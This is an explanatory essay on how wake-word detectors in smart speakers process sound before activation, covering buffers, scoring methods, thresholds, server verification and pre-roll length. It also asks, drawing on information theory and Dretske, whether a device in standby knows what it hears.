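# Wake words and whether a home assistant knows what it hears before activation

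## What a wake word does and what question it raises

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken requests. In the home it usually runs on a smart speaker. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025) describes a smart speaker as microphones, loudspeakers and a networked computer that typically relies on remote servers for processing. People mostly use these speakers to play music, set timers and ask questions. Amazon's Echo has an assistant called Alexa. On Google's Nest range, an assistant based on the company's Gemini AI models is replacing the older Google Assistant. Apple's Siri runs on phones, watches and speakers.

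People usually start a home assistant by saying a wake word, a word or phrase meant to activate it. Echo owners can choose among "Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer", "Echo" and "Ziggy". Google uses "Hey Google", and its *Gemini for Home voice assistant* keeps that phrase on every Google speaker released since 2016.

### Why the microphone is already on

A wake word works only if the device is already picking up speech when somebody says it. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told PolitiFact that an Echo is always listening because "there's no way for it to respond to the wake word otherwise", though it is not always transmitting. Pressing the off button on an Echo cuts the power to its microphones, so the wake word no longer works.

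A button to start the assistant would avoid all this. In *Always On*, a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, Gray (2016) argues against relying on one because some people cannot use their hands and others, such as surgeons, have them full. Gray also explains that constant checking used to drain a phone's battery because the main processor had to stay awake to handle input from any sensor. It became practical after manufacturers began adding small, efficient co-processors, in about 2008, that could handle this input while the rest of the phone slept. Gray separates devices that wait for a spoken phrase from those, like baby monitors and security cameras, that transmit all the time. The forum's later guide, *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices* (2017), calls the waiting kind "always ready".

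In standby, the device waits with its microphone on and checks the sound only for its trigger. According to Google, a device in standby processes snippets a few seconds long, and if a snippet contains no activation, the device does not send it to Google or save it there. Activation occurs when the device registers, rightly or wrongly, that somebody has addressed it, and begins to record speech or send it to be interpreted. On an Echo, a blue light comes on and the device sends a recording to Amazon's servers. Software there transcribes the recording, interprets the request and returns a response, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

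That recording includes sound from just before the wake word, called the pre-roll, to catch the whole request. Amazon includes a fraction of a second, and Google may include a few seconds. The pre-roll comes from the buffer, a short-term memory that the device continually overwrites.

In this design, generally called gating, speech reaches the parts of the system that can understand or store it only after a trigger. The gate does not always close right after a reply. Jungco (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying ‘Hey Google’* that Google's newer assistant keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each reply so that people can ask a follow-up question. Amazon has a similar Follow Up Mode, which it turns on when a customer joins Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa. The question here is whether the assistant knows what somebody says in front of a device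 in standby, and whether the device's design can ensure that it does not.

### Five things that "listening" can mean

Public statements on whether these devices listen look flatly contradictory. In a 2018 letter to US lawmakers, which CNN (2018) obtained, Apple wrote that the iPhone "doesn't listen to consumers" except to recognize "Hey Siri". McClure (2026), in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*, has Alexa devices "technically always listening" but not always recording. Academic auditors such as De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, call the design "always-listening" without qualification. Most of the contradiction goes away once the verb is split up. "Listening" can mean any of these:

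1. picking up sound, as any live microphone does;
2. checking the sound for a pattern, such as the acoustic shape of "Alexa";
3. turning the sound into words;
4. storing the sound or the words;
5. acting on what somebody said.

This order is usual but not necessary. Some Echo devices can check for the sound of a smoke alarm or breaking glass if the owner sets them to, and detecting one can lead to an action without any transcript. Sending sound elsewhere changes where the other things happen and who controls them, so it is not a sixth meaning.

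None of the makers denies that its devices pick up sound or check it. Amazon uses "listen" in two senses within two sentences. It says Echo devices "listen for the sound waves of the wake word while ignoring everything else" and can therefore detect it "without listening in on your personal conversations". Amazon admits to checking sound for a pattern but denies roughly what we would call eavesdropping, which involves taking in the words. On its help page, Google answers the question "Is Google Assistant listening to me all the time?" without saying yes or no. It describes standby and rules out sending speech to Google or anyone else in that state.

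So the denials cover the later items on the list, some more firmly than others. Amazon states explicitly that the device stores no audio and sends none to the cloud unless it detects the wake word or somebody presses the button. "Stores" must mean something like "keeps" here, since a device has to hold a few seconds of sound to check them. Google makes an exception. According to its *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, a device with one particular setting on temporarily stores short recordings when the assistant activates or "nearly activates", so it can store speech that did not activate the assistant. The denial that the device turns speech into words is mostly implicit. Amazon describes the detector, the small program that scores sound for the wake word, as matching acoustic patterns, and it mentions transcripts only for requests in the cloud.

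Gray goes further than the makers need to and argues that a phone in standby is "not really 'listening'", because it uses the microphone as just another environmental sensor, like the gyroscope. This seems right about what the detector extracts from the sound, but it is less convincing about what the microphone takes in, which can include a sentence about somebody's health. A gyroscope doesn't pick up anything like that, and Gray concedes that voice data has its own social and legal significance.

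The distinction matters most when a company truthfully denies doing one of these things but its product does the others. Apple has announced Siri Recap, a feature for its newest watches that takes notes on the wearer's conversations through the day. Apple says it neither records nor stores audio. The watch does, however, send encrypted sound to a sealed-off part of the wearer's iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Apple's servers then turn the condensed text into a summary and send it back to the wearer. The wearer can look up later what people talked about even though there is no recording, so a promise not to record is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

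A wake word does not guarantee gating either. In *Your Home Remembers*, Sant, Luque and colleagues (2026) built a tablet assistant that answers to "OK Aura" and also serves as a household memory. When somebody presses a record button, the system transcribes the family's conversation, labels the speakers and saves the text so that anyone can ask about it later. The wake word gates these questions but not the recording, which runs through a separate recorder. Other designers deliberately leave out the gate. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) surveys assistants that follow human conversation and offer suggestions without anyone addressing them.

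Ordinary users are unlikely to work this out from the word "listening". Shouli and colleagues reviewed 171 papers and report that people often poorly understand how such devices work and how much private information the devices capture.

### Findings, and why knowing matters

Most of what a microphone picks up in a home is unimportant. The question of whether the assistant knows what it hears arises when the sound contains a finding, meaning a fact about the household that matters to someone's interests, such as an illness or a threat. The assistant has acquired a finding once it holds it in a form it can use, recall or pass on. A finding can be present in the sound before anything has acquired it.

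Some findings are deliberately sought. An owner may set an Echo to detect smoke alarms in order to learn of a fire, and Sant and colleagues give the example of an older adult who records a doctor's visit to recover the prescribed dosage afterwards. Other findings are accidental. Nobody set the system to look for them, and they turn up in sound it was handling for a different purpose. This can happen as easily after a correct activation as after a mistaken one. If somebody says "Hey Google" and asks for the weather while other people quarrel in the background, the device activates correctly but also records the quarrel by accident.

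Whether the assistant knows matters because people ordinarily think that knowing something can create duties. Someone who hears through the wall that the man next door has stopped taking his heart medicine has to decide whether to tell someone, urge him to see his doctor, or say nothing because it was private, while a neighbour who was out that evening has no such decision to make. Duties to tell, to warn and to keep a confidence can conflict, but they all seem to require knowledge, since nobody can pass on or loyally keep back what they never learned. People are sometimes blamed for not having listened, so there are exceptions. Still, a maker who can truthfully say that the assistant did not know has already answered many complaints, both from people who wanted it to speak up and from people who wanted it to stay out of their business.

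### A sentence in a kitchen

Suppose a man near a smart speaker tells his partner that he has stopped taking his heart medicine. Someone then says the wake word and asks for a ten-minute timer, which the assistant starts. Whether the assistant knows about the medicine may depend on when the man spoke.

He may have spoken twenty seconds before the wake word. The microphone picked up his sentence, and the detector checked it and found no match. Twenty seconds is well outside the pre-roll that either Amazon or Google describes, so the recording of the timer request should not contain his sentence.

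Or he may have finished speaking half a second before the wake word. A sentence like his takes about two seconds to say. Amazon's pre-roll of a fraction of a second might catch the end of "medicine" or nothing at all, while Google's few seconds might catch the whole sentence. The device sends whatever the pre-roll catches to the servers with the request for a timer, and software there processes the recording to set the timer.

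Or his own words may have set the device off. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* give the name "Alex" as an example of a sound that an Echo can mistake for "Alexa". Suppose the partner is named Alex and the man says, "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills." The light comes on and the speaker starts to record before anyone has addressed it or asked for a timer. This is a false activation. Amazon's servers double-check for the wake word and end the stream if they do not find it, but they must receive some of the audio first. Barrett and Liccardi's *Accidental Wiretaps* counts this kind of accidental recording as a problem on top of those the devices create when they work correctly.

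The accidental finding is the same each time, and the man's wishes about who should learn of it have presumably not changed. It would be strange if something as serious as a duty to warn depended on a gap of twenty seconds, and about as strange to treat a small pattern-matching program as the man's confidant because it once processed his voice.

### Who might come to know

The partner knows, because he told her. Beyond her, "does it know?" runs together several parties who could learn of the medicine separately.

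The obvious candidate for knowing what was said is the assistant itself, meaning the software on the speaker and the servers. It can retain information for later requests. Amazon says Alexa may remember that a customer likes Thai food and use this when the customer asks for a restaurant. The company is a separate candidate because it can hold records that the assistant never uses in conversation. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that Apple may keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier, but stores the audio only if the user opts in.

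The company's reviewers also check samples of what the assistant handled. Amazon has people review what it calls an extremely small sample of interactions. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, read the text of queries after Google has detached them from the user's account. A reviewer who came across the sentence about the heart medicine would understand it, quite possibly without knowing whose medicine it was.

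The device's owner, by contrast, would recognise the voice at once. Alexa's history page lets the account holder play back recordings, including those from false activations, and the account holder need not be either of the two people in the kitchen. It could be an adult daughter who set up the speaker for her father and still has it on her account. Sant and colleagues warn that a shared memory could also let one resident get at another's sensitive information, and they want user accounts, permissions and checks on who is speaking before anyone puts such a system into real use.

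A guest might ask the smart speaker a question and get an answer that draws on what the family said, or the device might pick up the guest's own words without the guest's consent. Google offers a Guest Mode that keeps voice queries out of the owner's Google account. Anyone in the room can switch it on, but someone has to think of it first. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Basu and Ranganathan, 2026) proposes an assistant that runs continuously but captures only its owner's voice. In the kitchen, that assistant would keep the man's sentence if the device were his and drop it if the device were his partner's.

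## How a device listens before it is activated

Suppose the man in the kitchen takes one second to say "heart medicine", and nobody has said a wake word. Apple, Amazon and Google have published enough to trace what a device does with that second of sound, though not in equal detail. Apple described its "Hey Siri" detector in 2017 and a newer version for iOS 17, the 2023 iPhone software. Amazon's most precise account is a set of requirements, last updated in November 2023, for other companies that build Alexa into their products. Google's current help pages are vaguer, but a Google team published an early scoring method that is simple enough to work through by hand.

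### Samples and the buffer

The device measures the signal from its microphone thousands of times a second and keeps each measurement, or sample, as a number. Apple gives a rate of 16,000 samples a second, and Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* uses the same rate. Amazon allows 320 bytes for each hundredth of a second, or two bytes a sample, so "heart medicine", which takes about a second to say, takes up about 32,000 bytes. At this point the samples are an ordinary recording, and anyone who could play it back would understand the words.

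The samples go into the buffer. Amazon's recommended design uses a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that a program fills in order. When the program reaches the end of the block, it starts again at the beginning and writes over the oldest samples. Later sound overwrites "heart medicine" as it would any other words, and a program that then tries to read the old position gets the newer sound.

How long a device keeps sound before activation depends on the size of its buffer. Fortune (2017) reported that, according to the companies, an Echo or Google Home held about one second of sound at a time. Google now describes snippets of a few seconds. Amazon's requirements don't specify a length, but they imply at least one second, because the buffer has to supply the wake word, which lasts half a second in Amazon's example, and the half second of sound before it. Amazon (2018) told two US senators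 that the buffer on an Echo exists only in RAM, the working memory that empties when the power goes off, and that the device never records audio to its permanent storage.

Two programs need access to this memory. The detector reads new samples in a continuous loop. The program that streams sound to Amazon waits for a signal from the detector before it reads anything. The buffer itself does not keep the streaming program out, so the gate in this design is a rule about when that program reads memory it could have read at any time.

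### From samples to features

The detector usually works on a condensed description of the sound. Software cuts the samples into frames, each covering about a hundredth of a second in Apple's 2017 design, and measures each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands. These measurements are called features. The bands usually follow the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as human hearing does. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, a 2021 review by López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, describes systems with 20 to 128 bands. With 40 bands, a second of speech shrinks from 16,000 numbers to 4,000.

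The mel bands blur some detail, such as the fine structure that vibrating vocal cords leave in the sound, but they preserve enough information to identify the words. Ordinary speech recognisers have relied on the same kinds of features for decades, as López-Espejo and colleagues point out, so a recogniser that received the features for "heart medicine" could probably transcribe them. The man's words remain untranscribed at this stage because the device isn't running a recogniser on them.

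To save power, some systems first check whether anybody is speaking and pass only those stretches of audio to the wake-word detector. In a kitchen, this would filter out the hum of the fridge but let a person's speech through.

A device keeps the audio samples after computing features from them because later stages need the sound itself, either to check the wake word again or to send the audio to a server. Detection alone would require only the features.

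### Scoring the sound

Makers of home assistants use a detector that can recognise little besides the wake word. Some of the earliest keyword spotters did roughly the opposite, transcribing everything and searching the text. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, that method takes too much computing power for a small device and adds delay. Garai and Samui (2025) add in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* that searching for the wake word on a server would mean sending speech to the cloud all the time, which would use more power and reduce privacy.

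Apple's 2017 detector distinguishes only about twenty classes of sound, compared with thousands for Apple's main recogniser. The detector's small neural network takes in about twenty frames at once, or a fifth of a second, and gives a probability for each class. Most of the classes are fragments of "Hey Siri", such as the first part of an "s" between two particular kinds of vowel. The others cover silence and all other speech. Apple's newer detector has 23 classes: three for each of the seven basic sounds in its trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background.

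The "h" in "heart" and the "s" in "medicine" might briefly raise the scores for the matching parts of "Hey Siri". Nearly everything else the man says falls into the class for other speech. The network has no output for "medicine", and a sentence about football would produce much the same scores.

The detector still has to turn these scores into a decision. Picking the most likely class at each moment works badly. If the stretches of sound overlap, the detector can count one wake word twice. If they don't, a wake word can be split between two stretches and score too low in both.

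In 2014 Guoguo Chen, Carolina Parada and Georg Heigold published a simple solution, in what López-Espejo and colleagues call the first deep spoken keyword-spotting system, meaning the first in which a neural network's scores decided the matter directly. Their method averages each score over the most recent frames, which smooths out momentary spikes. It then looks back over a longer window, finds the highest smoothed score for each part of the phrase, and combines these peaks into one confidence score:

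$$C_j=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j-w<k\le j}\bar p_{i,k}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of parts in the phrase, *p̄* is the smoothed score for part *i* at frame *k*, *j* is the current frame, and *w* is the length of the window in frames. The formula multiplies the *n* peaks together and takes the *n*th root, which gives their geometric mean.

If the "okay" in "Okay Google" peaks at 0.9 and the "Google" at 0.6, the confidence is their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. For the same sound, a device with a threshold of 0.7 activates and one with a threshold of 0.8 does not. The geometric mean also penalises a missing part. If somebody says "okay" clearly and then something unlike "Google", with peaks of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.

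One weakness is that the formula ignores order, so "Google, okay" could score as well as "Okay, Google". Apple's 2017 rule takes order into account by keeping a running total for each position in the phrase:

$$F_{i,t}=\max\{s_i+F_{i,t-1},\;m_{i-1}+F_{i-1,t-1}\}+q_{i,t}$$

At each frame *t*, a speaker at position *i* is either still making the same sound or has just moved on from the one before it. The terms *s* and *m* adjust the total for staying or moving, based on how long these sounds last in real speech. The rule takes the higher total and adds *q*, the logarithm of the network's score for that sound at that moment, to get the new total for position *i*. The total for the last position peaks just after somebody has said the whole phrase in the right order.

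This also limits what the scoring step can retain. It carries forward roughly one total per position in the phrase and a count of frames, and nobody could recover "heart medicine" from those. The device still holds the man's words in the buffer until new sound overwrites them.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors differ mainly in the network that produces the scores. About 44 percent of the systems that Garai and Samui surveyed used convolutional networks, which scan the features for local patterns. Another 12 percent used transformers, which can relate sounds that are further apart. The steps after scoring have changed less. *Low bit quantization and quantization aware training for small footprint keyword spotting*, an Amazon paper, describes one type of detector in industrial use that still smooths the network's score over a sliding window before testing it. The household memory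 system from Sant and colleagues runs a small recurrent network, which processes the features in sequence, on the latest sound in a tablet's buffer.

Building the detector out of a speech recogniser would be a bigger change. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) take the encoder from an existing recogniser, the part that turns sound into the internal representation the recogniser uses to produce text. They run it on a 1.5-second window, average the output into a single list of numbers, and compare this with the average for 40 recordings of people saying the wake word. The detector activates if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction as vectors, reaches a threshold.

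The window moves forward a tenth of a second at a time, so each moment of speech passes through the encoder about fifteen times. The method needs no further training of the recogniser, and it still worked fairly well after the team halved the number of encoder channels. In the longer term, they want a single speech model to detect speech, recognise the wake word and transcribe the request.

This affects how reassuring it is that a detector only looks for a wake word. Apple's small network could not have transcribed "heart medicine" however it was instructed. A full recogniser's encoder computes much of what is needed for a transcript, even if the device uses the result only to look for a wake word. Kim and colleagues ran their timing tests on eight cores of a server processor, which has much more computing power than the tiny chip that runs a phone's detector. But limited computing power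 was one of the main reasons for building detectors that could not transcribe, and it is becoming less of a constraint.

*Jarvis* (2026), an assistant for conversations among several people, uses the wake word "hey agent" to determine when to respond, but it transcribes speech whether or not anyone says the phrase. Its detector scores every 80 milliseconds of sound for the wake word and triggers a second model when the score exceeds 0.90. Meanwhile, a speech recogniser transcribes each participant's audio. If the detector misses the wake word but it appears in the transcript, the assistant activates anyway.

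### Setting the threshold

A detector can mistakenly activate when nobody has addressed the device, or fail to activate when somebody has. Lowering its threshold catches more mumbled or distant wake words, but also more words that merely resemble one. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a gate that judges whether speech is meant for the device without needing a wake word. Raising the gate's threshold from 0.70 towards 0.85 makes its activations more reliable but causes it to miss more genuine requests.

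Only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once. Without one, somebody has to decide which error is worse. Users notice a missed activation because they have to repeat the request, and they may get annoyed. A false activation can go unnoticed, and the person it affects may not have been using the device. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to worry about misses, although Garai and Samui also count low false acceptance as a requirement, for privacy reasons.

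Developers usually set a tolerable rate of false activations, then choose the threshold that misses the fewest real uses of the wake word. Kim and colleagues allowed up to one false activation per two hours of continuous test speech. Apple wanted to measure rates as low as one a week, so it needed thousands of hours of podcasts and other sound without the wake word.

A commercial detector has to be very selective because it makes so many decisions. An Alexa device makes about 2.4 million decisions a month, or nearly one a second, about whether to wake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over Alexa recordings. Even one mistake per million decisions would cause a couple of false activations a month.

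The threshold can vary. Apple's 2017 design had a normal threshold and a lower one. A score between the two did not activate Siri, but it made the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, in case somebody had said "Hey Siri" unclearly and was about to try again. Owners of Google speakers can change the sensitivity in the Google Home app, according to Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant*, so two identical speakers may respond differently to the same sentence.

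A device can also keep sound that falls just short of the threshold after it leaves the buffer. Google has a setting, off by default, that can save up to 20 recordings of these near activations a day on the device. It can also save a transcript of up to the first 20 words. Google says these stay on the device for up to 63 days unless the user deletes them sooner, and that the device may give no sign that it is storing them. The device uses them to adjust its detector and sends Google a summary of the changes, but not the recordings.

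"Heart medicine" sounds nothing like "Hey Google" and should not come close to matching it. But if the man had begun his sentence with something that did come close, and the setting had been on, the device could have stored the whole sentence as text for nine weeks without the assistant activating.

### A larger check on the device

Many devices check for the wake word with a small detector first. It has to run all day on little power, so it does little computation and is fairly crude. When it finds a possible wake word, it starts a larger model that examines the same stretch of sound again before the device responds.

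On an iPhone, the small detector runs on a low-power processor that stays on while the main processor sleeps. Apple says the phone discards any audio in which this detector finds no trigger phrase. If the detector finds a possible match, the main processor wakes up and checks the audio with a larger network. In Apple's first version, the small network had five layers of 32 units and the larger one had five layers of 192, which gave it 36 times as many connections between one layer and the next. The newer checker is a conformer, which combines a transformer's ability to relate sounds far apart in time with a convolutional network's ability to detect local patterns.

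The small detector can let through some false matches because the larger model checks them again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the small detector lets through one in 10,000 sounds that aren't the wake word, and the larger model lets through one in 100 of those. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one such sound in a million would pass both. But a name like "Alex" is likely to trigger both models for the same reason, so the second check removes fewer false matches than this suggests. The second check also increases the number of missed wake words. If each model accepts 98 percent of genuine wake words, only about 96 percent pass both. Engineers therefore set the small detector to miss very few wake words and leave most of the rejecting to the larger model.

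As a result, more household speech reaches the larger model than activates the assistant. If the man says "Seriously, I've stopped taking it", the first word may be enough to wake a phone's main processor, which then checks only the part that resembled the trigger.

On personal devices such as the iPhone, Apple also checks who is speaking. During setup, the owner says five sample phrases, which the phone uses to build a statistical description of the owner's voice. To stop other people from activating the phone, it compares each new trigger phrase with this description. The phone therefore extracts information about a speaker's identity before it activates, even from a bystander whose "Hey Siri" it ignores because the voice does not match the owner's.

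Once a possible request has passed these checks, Apple's system begins full speech recognition. Some of its remaining checks use the transcribed words to decide whether anyone was addressing Siri. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) also proposes a check after transcription.

### The check on the server

Amazon checks for the wake word a second time on its servers, a step it calls cloud verification. In its design for Alexa products made by other companies, the detector marks where the wake word starts and ends in the buffer and signals the streaming program. That program sends audio samples in pieces a hundredth of a second long, starting half a second before the wake word. It keeps sending while the server checks for the wake word with a more powerful model.

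If the server does not find the wake word, it sends back a StopCapture instruction. According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the device then closes the stream and turns off its blue light, if it has one. Amazon also lists "election" and "Alexis" as words that can be mistaken for "Alexa". The server can also reject the word "Alexa" in an Amazon commercial, which a detector on the device might well accept because the word was actually spoken.

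When the man says "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills", the server receives the half second of audio before the name, and whatever he says while the check is running, before it rejects "Alex". The developer documents state that Amazon discards the utterance at that point, but this can't be true of every false activation, because customers can find recordings of some in their Alexa history. Presumably those include cases in which the server made the same mistake as the device.

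Apple used a server check in 2017 too. If Siri's main recogniser detected "Hey Seriously" instead of "Hey Siri", the server signalled the phone to go back to sleep. In iOS 17, Apple runs the whole trigger system on the device if the hardware can handle speech recognition. A later check can then reject a false trigger without the audio leaving the phone.

If the wake word passes the check, the stream continues until the request is over. Amazon closes it when the user stops speaking or when its software has identified the request. The tablet system from Sant and colleagues waits for two seconds of silence. Anyone who starts talking within those two seconds may be recorded, so speech can be caught at the end of a request as well as at the beginning.

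### Why makers keep the pre-roll, and how long it is

Amazon and Google give different reasons for including sound from before the wake word. Amazon uses this pre-roll to measure background noise, such as an extractor fan, so that its recogniser can make out the request more easily. Any words in the pre-roll are incidental to this purpose, and half a second of fan noise would be more useful than half a second of conversation. Google includes the earlier sound to catch the entire request, so it may need the words in it.

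A device also needs audio from before activation because the detector recognises a wake word only once most or all of it has been spoken, so a recording that began at activation would miss the word. To send the wake word for a second check, the device has to retrieve it from the buffer. A margin of extra audio also allows for error in finding the start of the word, which Amazon wants located to within 50 milliseconds.

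Amazon has changed how it describes the length of the pre-roll, the audio from before the wake word. In 2014, Amazon told customers on its help page to expect "a few seconds of audio before the wake word", according to a March 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. The order and Amazon's current privacy page both refer to a fraction of a second. It is unclear whether Amazon shortened the pre-roll or described it loosely at first.

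The most exact current figure is 500 milliseconds, or 8,000 samples, from Amazon's developer requirements. These requirements apply to other companies' products with Alexa built in, but the figure fits what Amazon says about its own Echo devices. Google still says "a few seconds" without an exact number, and Apple gives no length in its two articles on its detector. For the man in the kitchen, half a second would capture a stray "medicine", which tells a listener very little, while a few seconds would capture his whole sentence.

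Amazon has also applied to patent a system with no fixed pre-roll length, which would let people say the wake word at the end of a command, as in "Play some music, Alexa". After detecting the wake word, the device would look back through the earlier sound, use pauses to find where the command began, and send everything from there. Amazon told BuzzFeed News that the technology was not in use. Such a device would need a buffer long enough to hold a whole request, and the amount of earlier speech it sent would depend on where the last pause fell. If the man finished his sentence and his partner said "Alexa" without leaving a gap, the software could treat the news about his medicine as the start of the command.

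## Whether holding a sound amounts to knowing what was said

For a few seconds after the man speaks, the buffer holds his sentence about the heart medicine as an ordinary recording. If the detector doesn't find the wake word, later sound overwrites the recording, and no other program reads it. One could say that the assistant knew about the medicine and then forgot, or that it never knew, which is closer to what the makers imply.

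Whether a home assistant that holds a sound knows what was said depends on what knowing requires. Information theory limits how much information about the speech can get past the detector. Philosophers have asked whether any part of a system has extracted a fact from a signal, and whether the system can use that fact. Psychologists have measured what people take in from speech they are trying to ignore. These approaches largely agree about sound that never leaves the buffer, but agree less about sound that does.

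### How much can get past the detector

A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what software can learn at second hand. Let *X* be the speech in the kitchen, *Y* the detector's output, and *Z* anything that later software works out from that output. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)\le H(Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the output, roughly the average number of bits needed to record it. Later processing cannot restore what the detector left out, so a data centre that receives only a "no" for each moment of speech can recover no more information about the speech than a cheap chip could.

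The limit is easy to work out for an Alexa device from the 2.4 million decisions a month reported by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Assume that the device activates 240 times, or eight times a day. The chance of an activation at any one decision is then *p* = 0.0001, and the entropy of a yes-or-no decision with that chance is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.0015\ \text{bit}$$

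Over 2.4 million decisions this comes to about 3,500 bits, or 440 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text. In the same month the microphone produces roughly 80 gigabytes of raw sound, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, which is nearly 200 million times as much.

The 240 is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. A household with 1,000 activations a month would have a limit of about 1,600 bytes. The limit also holds if the decisions aren't independent. If activations cluster around breakfast, the output becomes more predictable and the true amount of information falls below the limit. The calculation does assume that the detector passes on only a yes or no, and that later software has no other access to the sound.

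The detector makes about two decisions while the man speaks his sentence, twenty seconds before the wake word. Each "no" was almost certain in advance, so it conveys only about 0.00014 bit of information. Anyone could infer from it only that nobody in the kitchen said something close to "Alexa".

However, limiting how much information the detector outputs doesn't limit what that information is about. Whether a man is taking his heart medicine can be answered in one bit. If somebody retrained the detector to respond to "stopped taking", its output could convey that and stay well within 440 bytes. The philosopher Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, makes the general point that one can average how much information messages carry, but not what they are about. So the calculation is reassuring only alongside evidence about what the detector responds to. Even the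 output of a detector trained to respond only to its wake word reveals something about the household, because its activation times show when somebody was at home and awake.

### What the limit leaves out

Real detectors pass on a little more than a yes or no. Amazon's detector, for example, puts two marks around the wake word. If each mark picks out one of the 32,000 samples in the last two seconds, it takes 15 bits, so 240 activations a month add about 900 bytes. That triples the total, which is still tiny. If a detector passed on a one-byte score with every decision, the limit would rise to 2.4 megabytes.

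The pre-roll is a much bigger exception. Half a second of sound is 16,000 bytes, so a single activation sends about 36 times as much data as the detector's decisions could convey in a month. A three-second pre-roll would be 96,000 bytes, and the recording of the request adds more. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here, because the server now receives sound directly as well as the detector's decisions.

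The limit also doesn't cover the features inside the detector, the condensed measurements that it scores. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) tested how much features of this kind reveal about a speaker when the words are gone. They took four published filters meant to make always-on microphones more private. One samples the sound very coarsely, one keeps only frequencies below 300 hertz, one blurs the spectrum, and one, called Kirigami, tries to detect speech and cut it out. A speech recogniser got nearly all the words wrong in audio processed by any of these filters.

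The team then computed mel spectrograms, the same general type of feature wake-word detectors use, from 5,000 speech clips. They trained classifiers to tell men from women, teenagers from people in their seventies, and American speakers from Indian ones, which they treat as a measure of ethnicity. The classifiers could still do this with what Chhaglani and colleagues call "concerning accuracy". At the setting they used, Kirigami was the most effective at hiding the words but the least effective at hiding information about the speakers.

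Their summary score divides a classifier's accuracy on filtered sound by its accuracy on raw sound, then averages over the traits, so it is not a percentage of information leaked. A classifier that guesses between two equally common groups is right half the time, so a filter that removed every trace of the speaker would still score above 0.5. Teenagers and people in their seventies are also about as easy to tell apart as two adult age groups could be.

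Still, a program could probably learn more from a wake-word detector's features than the experiment suggests, because nobody has deliberately damaged those features. A program with access to them might work out that an elderly man was speaking, and might well transcribe him. Chhaglani and colleagues give the example of software that infers whether a child or an old person is alone in the house. They propose giving other programs only a few simple measurements, such as loudness and how often the sound wave crosses zero. A classifier using features they had selected still identified 81 percent of the clips in a standard collection of everyday sounds. Such measurements would suit a device that listens for alarms or coughs, but a device that has to recognise a spoken wake word needs more detail.

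### Hearing a fact without picking it out

The 440 bytes measure only what leaves the detector. The buffer itself contains the man's full sentence, and Dretske (1981) offers a way to describe this in *Sensation and Perception*. He objects to treating seeing and hearing as low-grade forms of knowing, and distinguishes them from knowing by how a system codes information.

For Dretske, a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing concerned, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact digitally. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the size and shape of the cup. An engineer would call the samples in the buffer digital because they are numbers, but in Dretske's sense they carry the speaker's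 words in analog form, along with his accent, his mood and the noise of the kettle.

Dretske illustrates the step from one form to the other with a speedometer connected to a box that plays four tones, one for each gear a learner driver should use. The speedometer distinguishes 100 speeds, which takes about 6.6 bits. At 43 miles an hour the box plays its third tone, which covers everything from 25 to 49 and carries only 2 bits. The box classifies the speed by discarding its exact value. Dretske considers this loss essential because a system that passes on everything it receives has not recognised anything.

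A wake-word detector is much like the tone box, but with only two tones. It detects only whether somebody has said the wake word, and nothing in a standby device detects that somebody has mentioned heart medicine.

Dretske argues that a system in this position does not know the fact, though it may have heard the sound that carries it. In his example, you glance at a playground and see 27 children, all in plain view. The number was in what you saw, because you would have seen something different if there had been 26. But you didn't count, so you don't know or even believe that there were 27.

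It is harder to say whether the assistant at least hears the sentence. Dretske counts something as a sensory representation only if it makes information available to a part of the system that could put it to cognitive use, and he denies that the speedometer and its tone box see anything. In a device with only a small detector, the buffer would be no more like hearing than a loop of tape is. But a home assistant also has a speech recogniser, on its servers or in the device, and the buffer exists partly to supply it. That makes the buffer look more like a sense. "It hears but does not know" is a fair description of a whole assistant in standby, though less flattering than Amazon's phrase about "ignoring everything else".

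The comparison with the senses also makes the importance of timing less strange. Dretske describes experiments by George Sperling and others in which people saw nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only three or four, but a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters vanished could determine which ones. Information about all the letters must have briefly outlasted the display for people to extract the part the marker indicated. The pre-roll works similarly. The wake word comes after the man's sentence and causes the system to fetch and interpret sound that it would otherwise have lost within twenty seconds.

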